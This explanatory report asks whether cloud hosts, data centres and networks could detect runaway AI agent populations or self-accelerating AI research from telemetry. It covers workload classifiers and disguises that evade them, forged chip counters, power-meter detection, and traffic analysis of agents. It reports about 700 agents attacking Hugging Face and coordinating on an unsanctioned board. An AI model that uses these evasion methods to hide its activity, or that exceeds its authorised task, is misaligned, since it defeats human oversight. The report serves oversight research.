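# Detecting runaway autonomous AI research from network and cloud telemetry alone

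## What is being looked for, and what can an infrastructure operator see?

Telemetry is the record a computer system produces of its own operation, such as how much traffic it carried, how much power it drew, which jobs ran and what the customer owes. It leaves out content, so it may show that two machines exchanged four megabytes at 03:12 but not what the data meant. Infrastructure operators, the companies that run the clouds, data centres and networks other people use, collect it mainly to bill customers correctly and keep machines working. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that records cloud companies largely already have can also show what kind of AI computation a customer is running, and how much. It is harder to say whether such records could also reveal AI systems working on their own, or AI research that uses its own results to drive further research.

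In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a cloud company rents 200 AI accelerators (chips built for the parallel arithmetic that AI needs) to a customer, or tenant, that develops small language models. For a year, the tenant's jobs have started on weekday mornings and tailed off around seven in the evening. Then in one month the bill doubles. Jobs now start every few minutes, at all hours and every day of the week, and most finish within an hour. The tenant's machines have also begun sending small requests at a steady rate to code repositories and another company's AI service. The cloud company must decide whether AI agents, programs in which an AI model chooses its own next step and carries it out, are now running the work on their own.

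Several ordinary explanations fit these records. The tenant may have hired a team on the other side of the world, or bought a tool that launches hundreds of experiments from one command. Someone may have stolen the password. Or the staff may have deliberately handed the work to agents and be reading the results. This last case is hard to tell from runaway research, because the records would look much the same if nobody were reading the results.

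### The two targets

A *self-directed agent population* is a large group of AI agents that pursue goals, often shared ones, that no person assigned them. In an *accelerating research loop*, AI systems do AI research, and the results make the next round of that research faster. Either is *runaway* if it continues or grows beyond what the responsible people authorised or can follow.

Agents can go beyond their assigned task without doing AI research. In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and about 1,200 traded messages on an unsanctioned board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). The agents were trying to get past a hacking test. People had assigned them the test but not the break-in, and neither involved AI research.

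OpenAI's own research department comes close to being an example of the second without the first. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and agents put in 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since tracking began in January 2025. The company believes that its agents are meaningfully speeding up research, though it expects overall progress to lag behind these numbers. Its people still set the priorities, judge the results and decide whether to scale up or pause. Whether this is already a loop depends on how much of the gain goes into better agents, but OpenAI is deliberately moving towards one, since it wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. All of this work is authorised, and OpenAI publicises it.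 The worry about such loops is where they lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the end point as systems that fully build their own successors, and warns that this might raise the risk of people losing control.

From outside, authorised and unauthorised groups of agents can look alike. In April 2026 Anthropic published a demonstration in which nine copies of its model Claude worked in parallel on an open-ended AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing findings through a common forum. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the agents closed 97% of the performance gap on the task over 800 cumulative hours, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. A forum set up by staff and a message board improvised by agents would probably leave much the same trace in network records, with many programs reading from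 and writing to one place.

The computing bill is also a poor guide. Anthropic's project cost roughly $18,000 in computing, or about $22.50 per agent-hour. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a single heavy user among OpenAI's researchers can spend up to $23,000 on coding agents in a day.

### Training, inference and agents

An AI model is a very large set of numbers. *Training* is the computation that sets them, by repeatedly running the model on large amounts of data and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. *Inference* is using the finished model to answer questions, which leaves the numbers unchanged.

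Training and inference place different demands on hardware. Heim and colleagues expected the largest training runs of 2024 to use tens of thousands of accelerators at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of communication among the machines and little traffic to or from the internet. Inference for the public is less regular because it depends on when people make requests.

An agent runs inference in a loop. The model receives a task and writes a command, an ordinary program executes the command and returns the output to the model, and this repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The model may run on accelerators in one company's data centre while the program runs on a machine rented from another company. The first company then sees only inference and the second sees only a program making web requests, so neither can see the whole loop.

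In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks, often as an agent, and the training process adjusts its parameters according to how well it did. A single job can then combine training, inference and agents, so the assumption that a training run barely uses the network is less reliable than it used to be.

### Five claims

Before concluding that a doubled bill indicates a runaway, the cloud company would have to establish up to five things, listed here roughly in order of difficulty.

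1. AI is running.
2. It is acting as agents.
3. No person is steering it.
4. It is doing AI research.
5. That research is speeding up.

A self-directed population requires claims 1 to 3. An accelerating loop requires claims 1, 2, 4 and 5, and only a loop that has also escaped supervision requires all five. An operator 80% confident of each claim, given the ones before it, would be only 33% confident of all five together.

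Claim 1 is the easiest to check. Graphics and scientific computing also use accelerators, but Heim and colleagues think an operator can probably tell this work apart from AI by its measurable properties. Claim 2 is harder to check when the agent is split as just described, with no single company hosting all of it.

Claim 3 concerns an absence, which a high volume of work does not establish. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that by June 2026 its staff at the 99th percentile of use regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work in a day by running agents in parallel, so one person can be responsible for far more activity than they could produce alone. A lack of human input does not establish the claim either. Udinmwen reports that OpenAI's agents now complete 46% of research tasks in the two-to-four-hour range without help, and all of those tasks had an owner who wanted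 them done. Human input is more common in longer tasks. OpenAI found at least one human intervention in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. But an operator might miss a single intervention in an afternoon's logs, and may not be able to recognise one at all.

Claim 3 can be hard to establish even with full access. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff traced a security alert on 27 June to agents but decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.

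Claim 4 is hard to assess from telemetry because most research activity resembles ordinary software work. OpenAI sorts its agents' work with a scheme from the research group Epoch AI, which divides AI development into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The running phase includes training runs and evaluations, which produce detectable activity on accelerators. The other phases consist mostly of text and code passing through a model, as they would at any software firm whose staff use agents. Even the running phase may go undetected. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators filter by scale first and ignore the vast majority of jobs, which makes sense for catching one enormous training run, but a research loop could spend much of its time on experiments far too small to pass that filter.

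Claim 5 needs some measure of research progress, and even the people with the best data have not settled on one. OpenAI reports record experiment counts, but says that its supply of computing has also grown significantly and that the numbers that are easy to gather are hard to interpret. An operator has only the easy numbers, and usually fewer of them. In its records, a research team that is getting faster may look the same as one with a bigger budget.

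### Who records what

Six kinds of record matter most.

| Signal | What one entry holds | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Flow record | Addresses, ports, times and byte counts for one network connection | Internet provider, cloud host |
| Domain lookup | The name of a site or service that a machine tried to find, and when | Whoever runs the lookup service, often the internet provider or cloud host |
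| Chip counter | How busy a chip's cores and memory were, or how many operations it performed | Cloud host, in some cases |
| Scheduler log | A job's start, end and size, and the machines it ran on | Whoever runs the scheduler: the cloud host or the tenant |
| Invoice | What the customer rented or consumed, for how long, at what price | Any operator that bills the customer |
| Identity call | Which account or program requested permission to use which resource | Cloud host |

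The cloud host can see the most. Heim and colleagues examined the privacy policies of large and small providers, interviewed six, and sorted the data hosts collect into layers. The first layer is customer details such as names, payment cards and IP addresses, much of which a customer can fake. The second is the hardware requested and the hours used, which a customer can hardly alter because the host bills by them. Hosts also measure power draw and traffic between machines for maintenance, and some measure how hard each chip is working. A customer can distort these measurements by changing how its software runs, though this would probably slow the software down.

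Some of these sources are weaker than they look. A tenant that rents whole machines often runs its own scheduler on them, and the host then logs one long rental where the tenant logs ten thousand jobs. Such a host would not see the sharp change in job times in the invented case. Nvidia's H100 accelerator already measures operations, memory accesses and power, among other things, but engineers designed its counters for debugging. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, judges them the weakest of three designs for metering chips if the tenant is set on cheating. Ansari also notes that a host's records do not cover machines that a company owns itself, or work that a customer has spread over several hosts.

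Several leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close partnerships with large companies that do. The operator and the developer it would be watching may therefore be the same company, or may depend on each other for a good part of their revenue.

A data-centre landlord rents floor space, electricity and cooling to tenants who bring their own machines. It can meter power by the room or the rack, and it knows who enters the building. Scheduler logs and chip counters belong to the tenant. European Union rules require data centres with 500 kilowatts or more of installed computing capacity to report to the authorities their energy use, the traffic in and out, and the amount of data they store and process. These figures are annual totals for a whole site, so they could help to show that a large facility exists but would reveal little about what happened there in a given week.

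An internet provider sees only the traffic that crosses its network. It can keep flow records, often only for a sample of that traffic, and it sees domain lookups if the customer uses its DNS service. Encryption hides nearly all of the content. For agent populations, the larger gap is probably that agents inside one data centre can exchange any number of messages without any of them reaching the provider.

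A content delivery network stores copies of websites close to their visitors and answers requests on the sites' behalf. To do this it normally has to decrypt the requests, so its logs can include the page requested and the visitor's self-reported browser, which an internet provider ordinarily can't read. But the logs cover only visits to its own clients' sites, so they don't show what an agent does elsewhere. An agent appears in them as an IP address with a pattern of requests, with no record of who launched it.

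Finally, the power supplier may have only one meter for an entire site. Training shows up on it as a long, high, steady load. Ansari reports that the language model BLOOM used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training, equivalent to a constant 150 kilowatts. Climate simulations and financial modelling can produce a similar load, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would mistake them for AI training.

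Totals of any kind can also hide large changes in how resources are divided. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI placed security restrictions on Astra, one of its models. Over the following week, in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, and the total barely changed. A host or power supplier watching only the total would have missed this shift.

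None of these records contains a model's prompts, answers or written reasoning, so an operator cannot use chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a developer checks the written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Cloud services are also typically designed so that the host cannot inspect customers' code or training data. Heim and colleagues concluded that a host cannot currently verify which model a customer is running, or what data went into it, without looking at the code or data directly.

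The records also don't show whether a person asked for the work, because that request would be in a conversation, an email or a prompt, which telemetry doesn't capture. An operator can ask the customer. Heim and colleagues suggest that hosts collect declarations from large customers about what they intend to run, compare these with an automated reading of the telemetry, and follow up where the two disagree or the reading is uncertain. A declaration helps only if the customer knows what its agents are doing, and in the cases that matter most it may not.

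### How to judge an alarm

Any method for detecting either target will raise some false alarms and miss some true cases. Four terms help describe its accuracy. The *detection rate*, or recall, is the share of true cases that raise an alarm. The *false-positive rate* is the share of innocent cases that raise one. *Precision* is the share of alarms raised by true cases. The *base rate* is how common true cases are among everything the operator checks.

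Suppose an operator checks 1,000 tenants, and agents have slipped their supervisors at 20 of them.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True cases | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Innocent tenants | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

The detection rate is 90% (18 of 20) and the false-positive rate is 5% (49 of 980), but precision is only about 27% (18 of 67). Nearly three of every four tenants the operator contacts have therefore done nothing unusual. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate may be too high in practice, given what could follow from reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

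Published results often give a single figure for accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct. In the table that is 949 out of 1,000, or just under 95%, but a detector that never raised an alarm would score 98% on the same tenants. A false-positive rate also means very little without its unit, because 5% per tenant per hour produces far more false alarms than 5% per tenant per year. Nobody knows the base rate for either target. It is very likely far below the 2% in the table, and a lower base rate means lower precision if the other two rates stay the same.

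## Can telemetry tell what a rented chip is doing?

Chip and power records bear most directly on the first of the five claims, that AI is running at all. *Workload classification* means inferring from these records whether a chip is training a model, running a finished one or doing neither.

In 2022 Tang and colleagues set a public classification challenge using data from MIT's Supercloud computing cluster, and in 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed monitoring computing to verify that developers obey rules on large training runs. Ansari reports that classifiers trained on data such as MIT's recognised AI training across ten model architectures with 95% accuracy, but in settings where nobody was trying to hide anything. In April 2026 Ansari rated the technique ready for use only where the operator cooperates, and knew of no systematic test against people trying to hide their activity. Two experiments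 later that year provided such tests.

### Why training looks different

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes each token by passing numbers through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by its own parameters, which are numbers set during training. This is the *forward pass*. Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so inference, which uses only the forward pass, needs about 2N operations per token for a model with N parameters.

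Training continues with a *backward pass*, which starts from the error in the model's output and works back through the layers to find how each parameter should change. Every layer now has two multiplications to do, each about as large as the one in the forward pass. One carries the error back to the layer before, and the other works out the changes to the layer's own parameters. The backward pass therefore adds about 4N operations:

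- Inference: 2N operations per token
- Training: 2N + 4N = 6N operations per token

If every operation uses the same amount of energy, training uses about three times as much energy per token as inference. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that this physically limits concealment, because a developer can change when the energy is used or train less, but cannot remove the difference and still update the model.

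The last step is the *optimizer update*, in which the program writes new values for the parameters. This probably depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the chip is briefly less active and draws less current. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update, which inference lacks, distinguished training more than any other feature.

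The threefold rule is of limited use to an operator because it applies per token, and the operator can't count tokens. A chip that reads three times as many tokens as a training chip does about as much arithmetic. The energy per operation also varies with the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which depend on whoever runs the machine. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements on Nvidia's A100 accelerator to calculate how much hidden computation a power record could not rule out. In the worst case, it was 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared number format. (The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41%. The bound fell to 5.9% only under the tightest restrictions they considered,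 which included letting the inspector re-run the declared work.

A snapshot of a chip's activity also can't reliably show whether the chip is being used for training. Rahman and Tajdari tried 286 non-training set-ups on one chip and measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic. In 101 of them (35%), the ratio fell within the range typical of training. A classifier therefore has to look at how the readings change over time.

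### Nine counters, once a second

Nvidia chips already supply the nine readings that Rahman and Tajdari used: how busy the cores are, how busy the memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. A program recorded them once a second without measurably slowing the chip. WAVE, another monitoring method, reads more detailed counters but adds at least 1,200% to the running time.

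The experiment covered 1,404 runs on nine models of GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of accelerator), from a laptop chip to Nvidia's B200 for data centres. Of these runs, 867 were training, including 421 in disguise, and 352 were inference. The other 185 included scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. Rahman and Tajdari cut the records into 30-second windows and summarised each in 166 numbers, such as the average power and how regularly it rose and fell. They then trained a *random forest* to classify the windows. A random forest combines the results of many decision trees, here 400, each of which applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the numbers.

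The forest classified 98.2% of windows correctly. It detected 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other windows, which could still mean many false alarms across a whole cloud. Precision was 97.4%, partly because more than half of the runs were training. Shortening the windows to five seconds made almost no difference, so an operator could get a result quickly.

Cloud companies keep buying new kinds of chip, so a classifier that worked only on familiar ones would soon be out of date. Rahman and Tajdari therefore trained their classifier on eight GPU models and tested it on a ninth, repeating the process until each of the nine had been the test model. On undisguised work, it scored 100% on eight of the models and over 99% on the other, the B200. Training on a variety of chips was important, since classifiers trained on a single consumer GPU often scored below 50% on data-centre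 hardware.

These are good results, but the tests covered a narrow range of innocent work. No run used more than eight chips, and none of the inference runs served many users at once, as a tenant with a popular AI product would constantly do. The false-positive rate for such a tenant is unknown.

### Disguised training

Rahman and Tajdari then ran five rounds in which they devised new ways to make training look like something else, tested them on the existing classifier, and retrained it. This produced 20 families of disguise. To estimate how well the retrained classifier would handle an unanticipated disguise, they left each family out of the training data in turn and tested the classifier on that family.

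| Round | Kind of disguise | Caught by the previous classifier | Caught after retraining on other disguises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Changing how busy the chip appears | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Passing training off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4 | Combinations, on one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4 | Spread over several chips | 71–100% | 100% |
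| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier's workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

When the training data included a disguise, the classifier caught every instance of it. On families of disguise missing from the training data, it averaged 95.2%, or 92.2% with the fifth round included. (Gargiulo and Kulp give this average as 98.2%, but that is the accuracy for the whole collection.) The lowest figure, 43%, was for a light form of training that changes only a small part of the model. The figure was at least 99.6% for every multi-chip disguise, which is encouraging because the largest training runs need many chips.

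Some disguises also raised the power draw of the rest of the computer, which the GPU's counters did not show. On one desktop computer, Rahman and Tajdari compared the GPU's own power reading with a meter at the wall socket. The rest of the computer drew 68 to 80 watts during ordinary AI and scientific work, but 180 to 230 watts during four of the disguises, because the main processor was working hard to support them.

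How much weight the fifth round deserves is debatable. Rahman and Tajdari call it "a disaster scenario for governance", comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's classifier. *Whitebox evasion is the baseline for GPU workload verification*, a forum post, replies that nobody would need to steal it, because countries that distrust each other would insist on inspecting any detector used to enforce a treaty between them. An evader would therefore normally know how the detector works. The post is probably right about treaties, in which case 43–87% is the range to plan around. A cloud host watching its tenants can keep its classifier private, but this would be harder to guarantee if the suspects were the host's own agents, working on its systems.

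A runaway research effort might not disguise its work, because agents that have drifted beyond their instructions may not know or care that anyone is classifying it. In that case, the results for ordinary training are the better guide.

### Who controls the counters?

All of these rates assume that the readings are genuine. Whether that is a safe assumption depends on who the suspect is.

In Rahman and Tajdari's first scenario, the suspect is a tenant, who controls the programs on the rented chips but not the operating system or hardware beneath them. The host reads the counters itself. In the second, the suspect owns or runs the hardware, for example when a regulator monitors a developer that has its own data centre. The developer controls all the software between the chip and the regulator, and could send made-up readings. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry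 on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that even high-end chips such as the H100 have no tamper-evident log, and that anyone with privileged control of the host machine can reset, forge or suppress the counters.

A tenant that rents a bare machine and installs its own operating system has much of an owner's power over the readings. Even an ordinary tenant may find a way to tamper with them. Manifund's *Adversarially robust workload classification using hardware sensors*, the page for Rahman's follow-up project, acknowledges that weaknesses in Nvidia's software, and in any operating system running alongside the workload, could let an evader insert false readings. The project plans to use hardware sensors instead.

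One remedy is to secure the counters. Rahman and Tajdari list three requirements: a protected path for reading the counters, a cryptographic signature on every reading, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring program. Kimpson and colleagues note that such tamper-resistant paths do not yet exist. The forum post adds that nothing currently makes chip manufacturers build them.

Monfared and colleagues looked for signals that would remain reliable even if both the host machine and the chip were untrustworthy. In their method, an inspector sends the chip a puzzle containing a fresh random number, so that nobody can prepare the answer in advance, and times the response. The inspector checks that the answer is correct, which is much quicker than finding it, and compares the time taken with what an idle chip of that model would need. A late answer suggests that the chip was busy with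 something else.

They built four such tests. Three load different parts of the chip, using a brute-force search, a calculation that must run step by step, and large matrix multiplications of the sort AI relies on. In the fourth, the inspector places a large block of random data in the chip's own memory and later, at an unpredictable moment, asks for a calculation that uses it. If someone has moved the block elsewhere to make room for other work, the data must travel over a slower connection and the answer arrives late. In a trial on Nvidia's T4 chip, a language model occupying 9 gigabytes of memory delayed answers to the brute-force search more than one occupying 2 gigabytes did.

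These timings show how busy a chip is, but not whether it is doing training or inference. Running the puzzles continuously also uses a good deal of power, and Kimpson and colleagues object that the tests still run on hardware the suspect controls. Monfared and colleagues offer the timings as rough indicators, not proof. An operator that already knows the chips are rented and busy would learn little from them about runaway research.

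### Measuring from outside the chip

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200 instead of using the counters. They sampled the current about ten million times a second, for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings cover 17 openly available language models in both training and inference, and 25 kinds of non-AI work, counting an idle chip as one. A random forest first classified each recording as AI or non-AI, then classified the AI recordings as training or inference. On language models absent from its training data, it chose correctly among training, inference and non-AI work 97% of the time.

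If the inspector owns the probe, forged counters no longer matter, because the reading goes from the cable to the inspector's instrument without passing through any software the suspect controls. The suspect can alter the reading only by changing what the chip is physically doing, which takes time away from training. Gargiulo and Kulp made another 680 recordings using four kinds of disguise. In the four language models for which they report the slowdown, the disguises reduced training speed by 28% to 69%, so a given run would take about 1.4 to 3.3 times as long.

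When trained on three kinds of disguise and tested on the fourth, their detector caught at least 99% of the fourth kind in three of the four cases. In the remaining case, again a light form of training, it caught between 48% and 88%. Adding a rule that looks for the brief dip of a single optimizer update raised that rate to at least 98%. The rule raised no extra false alarms on the recordings they used to tune it, but it did raise some on held-out recordings.

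The probe doesn't have to sample so fast. With about 1/256 as many samples, accuracy fell only to about 95%. But somebody has to install the probe, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that a regulator would probably need to monitor continuously on site. A cloud host owns the building where the probe would go, but an internet provider or content delivery network has no access to the cable.

A bigger concern is that the 97% may not hold up outside this experiment. The inference recordings only showed models reading text, not generating it. Reading a prompt takes a lot of arithmetic, while generating an answer depends more on memory speed, so the two load a chip differently. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and ran them on new H200 recordings. The one trained on disguises flagged 100% of ordinary prompt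 reading as training. The one without that training flagged only 2.4%, but it completely missed one of three runs in which training and inference shared the chip. An operator could not have told from either classifier which of these errors to expect.

### Checking against declared work

Kimpson proposes a different test, which needs no examples of hidden training. The inspector first records the chip's current while the chip does the work its operator has declared. The monitor then raises an alarm whenever the current departs from that pattern.

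Kimpson tried this with 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model. The test flagged at least 99.9% of five-second windows containing training, disguised or not. In continuous use, it caught all 188 periods of training hidden within inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time. That half-hour of inference produced no false alarms, but it is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour.

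The method also depends heavily on the first recording. In a smaller trial that used recordings from a single day, the monitor raised alarms on 29% of the same work done on other days. If the recording leaves out the declared work, the alarm sounds almost constantly and the inspector will notice. If the recording includes training, the monitor can miss hidden training without the inspector noticing. The inspector therefore has to control how the recording is made and regularly test the monitor with known training.

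An alarm here means that the chip did something undeclared, which was not necessarily training. Ordinary non-AI work kept the monitor in alarm 99.8% of the time. This may be an advantage for detecting runaways, because comparing a chip's activity with its declared work comes closer to checking what people authorised than searching for training does. The comparison would also help to check the declarations that Heim and colleagues want hosts to collect from large customers.

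The declaration has to be narrow. A tenant that serves one chatbot could list its workloads, but an AI developer tries new ones every day, and any declaration broad enough to cover them would also cover most of what a runaway research effort would do.

### One meter for the whole building

Putting probes on tens of thousands of chips would be a large undertaking. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a single power meter for the whole site could be enough. When many chips train one model, they all compute and then all pause to exchange results, about once a second. Power falls by around 30% during each pause. The rhythm drifts, partly because every step has to wait for the slowest chip, so their detector tracks its changing speed.

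The detector caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs in simulated power records, using five minutes of data and with a false-alarm rate of 1%. It needs at least two readings a second. When each reading was an average over one second, the detection rate dropped to 32%, so a meter that records only total consumption for billing would not work.

One false alarm per hundred five-minute windows comes to nearly three a day at each site. For longer monitoring, Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from successive windows and held false alarms to about 0.1% per run over a day. They tried eight kinds of disguise, and only one hid much of the training. Its strongest version concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute windows, but the combined test still caught 87% of such runs within a day. In a small experiment, that disguise required 93% more computation to reach the same result.

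The detector recognises a regular cycle, which innocent activity can also produce. Kimpson and colleagues mention bulk inference, groups of servers that only read prompts, repetitive non-AI programs, and the chips' own power controls. They set the 1% false-alarm rate using simulated inference, so it doesn't cover these cases. A data centre may also install batteries or other equipment to smooth its power draw and help the grid, and this could hide the cycle from the meter. None of these figures are based on real multi-chip measurements, partly because data-centre companies keep such records private.

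### Reinforcement learning and agents

All these experiments treat training and inference as different activities, but reinforcement learning combines them in one job. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) reports that generating the model's practice attempts took 49% to 58% of the time in its own measurements. Earlier studies cited in the paper put the share between roughly 70% and more than 90%. This generation uses the same software that companies use to serve models to customers.

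If a developer gives this generation its own group of chips, a classifier monitoring those chips would correctly label the work as inference, but would not detect that the output was being used to train the next version of the model. Other developers may run generation and training on the same chip. *CTRL* (2026) describes a system that generates attempts and updates the model on the same GPU at the same time. From outside, this might look much like the experiments above in which training was disguised by hiding it among inference, even though the developer is hiding nothing.

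Rahman and Tajdari list no reinforcement learning among their training runs, so their 98.2% result provides little evidence about it. Reinforcement learning may also produce a less regular rhythm at a building's meter. In one comparison in *CTRL*, a model in its "thinking" mode produced twelve times as many tokens per training step as the basic version, for the same number of answers. Long stretches of generation would then separate the updates, so a detector that expects a pause every second might not find one.

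This hardly matters for the first of the five claims, since both halves of the job are AI. The 2026 experiments largely settle that claim where a host can trust the readings. They don't settle the second claim, that the AI is acting as agents, because agents run on inference, and the chip does the same arithmetic for a token whether a person or a program asked for it. Agents might still leave a fainter trace. Gholipour and colleagues describe models that, when trained with tools, repeatedly reread a growing record of their work and wait while a tool runs. Agents in ordinary use probably produce the same stops and starts, but a chip serving hundreds of requests at once would blend them together, and none of these experiments tried to separate agents from other inference.

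A classifier adds little evidence on the other three claims. It cannot detect whether a person is steering. Detecting a training workload shows only that someone is training a model, which is a common reason to rent accelerators. A classifier could also count training runs and measure how long they last, but it could not show whether the results were good.

Workload classification is most useful when the host knows what to expect. If a tenant rents chips to serve a chatbot and then starts training on them, the host has good reason to ask why. The tenant from the earlier example, with its 200 accelerators and doubled bill, is a harder case. A classifier would probably show that most of its short jobs are training runs, which is normal for a company that develops small language models. If agents are launching those jobs, the agents may well be running on the chips behind the AI service that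 the tenant's machines keep contacting, and this host does not have records for those chips.

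## Can encrypted network traffic reveal AI agents at work?

The host in that example still carries the messages between the tenant's machines and the AI service, as does any internet provider along the route. Encryption hides what the messages contain, but not where they go, how big they are or when they pass. *Traffic analysis* uses those details to work out what people or programs are doing.

A flow record or domain lookup is often enough to show that a machine is using AI, because the large AI services have well-known names and addresses. The start of an encrypted connection also gives some information about the software that opened it. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites two fingerprinting methods, JA3 and JA4, that characterise the software library behind a connection, which may help to tell a script from a web browser. But a script that contacts an AI model might only be translating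 product descriptions, so an observer needs the pattern of the traffic to judge whether it is an agent.

### What leaks from a streamed reply

Chatbot replies usually appear a few words at a time, because the service *streams* them, sending each piece as soon as the model has produced it. An eavesdropper can exploit this as follows:

1. The user's program sends the prompt in a short burst, whose size roughly indicates the prompt's length.
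2. The model produces its reply token by token, and the service sends each token, or a small batch, in a separate message.
3. Encryption scrambles each message but adds only a constant amount to its length.
4. The eavesdropper notes the size and arrival time of every message and runs the sequence through a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Suppose each encrypted message contains one token plus 120 bytes of packaging. If an eavesdropper records messages of 124, 131 and 122 bytes, the tokens are 4, 11 and 2 characters long, and relatively few sentences fit a long run of these lengths. *Detecting Shadow AI* reports that Weiss and colleagues used token lengths to reconstruct 27% of AI assistants' replies and infer the topic of 53%.

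Some services send several tokens at once, which makes individual token lengths harder to infer. *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could still recognise a topic. The two Microsoft researchers used a language model to write 100 versions of a question about the legality of money laundering. They put each version to 28 commercial models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from the website Quora, and recorded the encrypted replies. They then trained three kinds of classifier to identify the topic, holding out a fifth of the phrasings for testing.

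Each classifier's score is the area under its precision-recall curve, roughly its average precision across all detection rates. The best classifier scored at least 97% on 17 of the 28 models. The lowest score was 71%, on Amazon's Nova Lite.

### One conversation among 10,000

Nearly half the recorded conversations were about money laundering, a far higher share than an internet provider would see. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), therefore describes an eavesdropper watching 10,000 random conversations, only one of which is on the topic. McDonald and Bar Or projected that the classifier could catch 20% of the target conversations for 17 models, and 50% for eight of those models, without flagging any others.

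These projections are fragile because McDonald and Bar Or scaled them up from a smaller test instead of running the classifiers on 10,000 innocent conversations for every target. Their figures imply that the test had about 2,300 innocent conversations. For OpenAI's o1-mini, the projected precision drops from 100% to 10.5% when the detection rate rises from 20% to 50%. A single false alarm in the test would produce that drop, because it scales to about four false alarms per 10,000 conversations, against an average of half a true alarm.

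Even zero false positives in 2,300 conversations is statistically compatible with a true false-positive rate of about 0.13%, or 13 false alarms per 10,000. At that false-positive rate and a 20% detection rate, precision would be only about 1.5%. McDonald and Bar Or advise interpreting the projections conservatively, but they argue that the consistency across models points to a genuine risk.

In the experiment, the classifier also trained on up to 8,000 recordings of the one topic it had to find, but no operator has thousands of recordings of runaway agents to train on.

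McDonald and Bar Or began warning AI providers in June 2025, before publishing their findings. OpenAI and xAI changed their services in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft now add text of random length to each streamed message, and Mistral does something similar. Other providers declined to act or never replied. On one model hosted by Microsoft, this padding lowered the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, and Microsoft no longer considers the risk practical.

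The leak that operators might use to find agents is also a privacy flaw that AI providers are trying to fix. Padding hides the length of each token, but not how often a program calls the model or how long it waits between calls. Those two patterns are probably more useful signs of an agent than token length.

### The rhythm of an agent

An agent's loop of model calls and tool use gives its traffic a rhythm. An invented minute of it might look like this:

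| Second | Other end | Sent | Received | What is happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI service | 30 kB | 2 kB, over 4 seconds | The model decides to read a web page |
| 5 | Domain lookup service | Under 1 kB | Under 1 kB | The program finds the website's address |
| 5 | Website | 2 kB | 400 kB | The program downloads the page |
| 7 | AI service | 70 kB | 3 kB, over 6 seconds | The model reads the page and writes some code |
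| 14 | None | – | – | The program tests the code on its own machine |
| 45 | AI service | 75 kB | 2 kB, over 4 seconds | The model reads the test results |

The requests to the AI service grow because the program often resends the whole record of its work with the latest tool output added. The program also sends the next request as soon as the tool finishes, without the pause a person would need to read and type.

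An agent's traffic pattern depends on where each tool runs. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *ANT*, recorded traffic from the coding agent Claude Code using a DeepSeek model. When the agent searched the web, nearly all the traffic went to the AI service, because the service runs the searches. When the agent fetched a particular page, the traffic also included domain lookups and a download.

### Identifying the agent and its task

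*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentPrint, a system that recognises particular agents from the timing and volume of their encrypted traffic. The system counts the packets (the small units in which networks carry data) and bytes in each short interval, then passes the counts to a neural network. Image generation, for example, appeared as traffic for a text description, followed by a wait and then a large burst of data.

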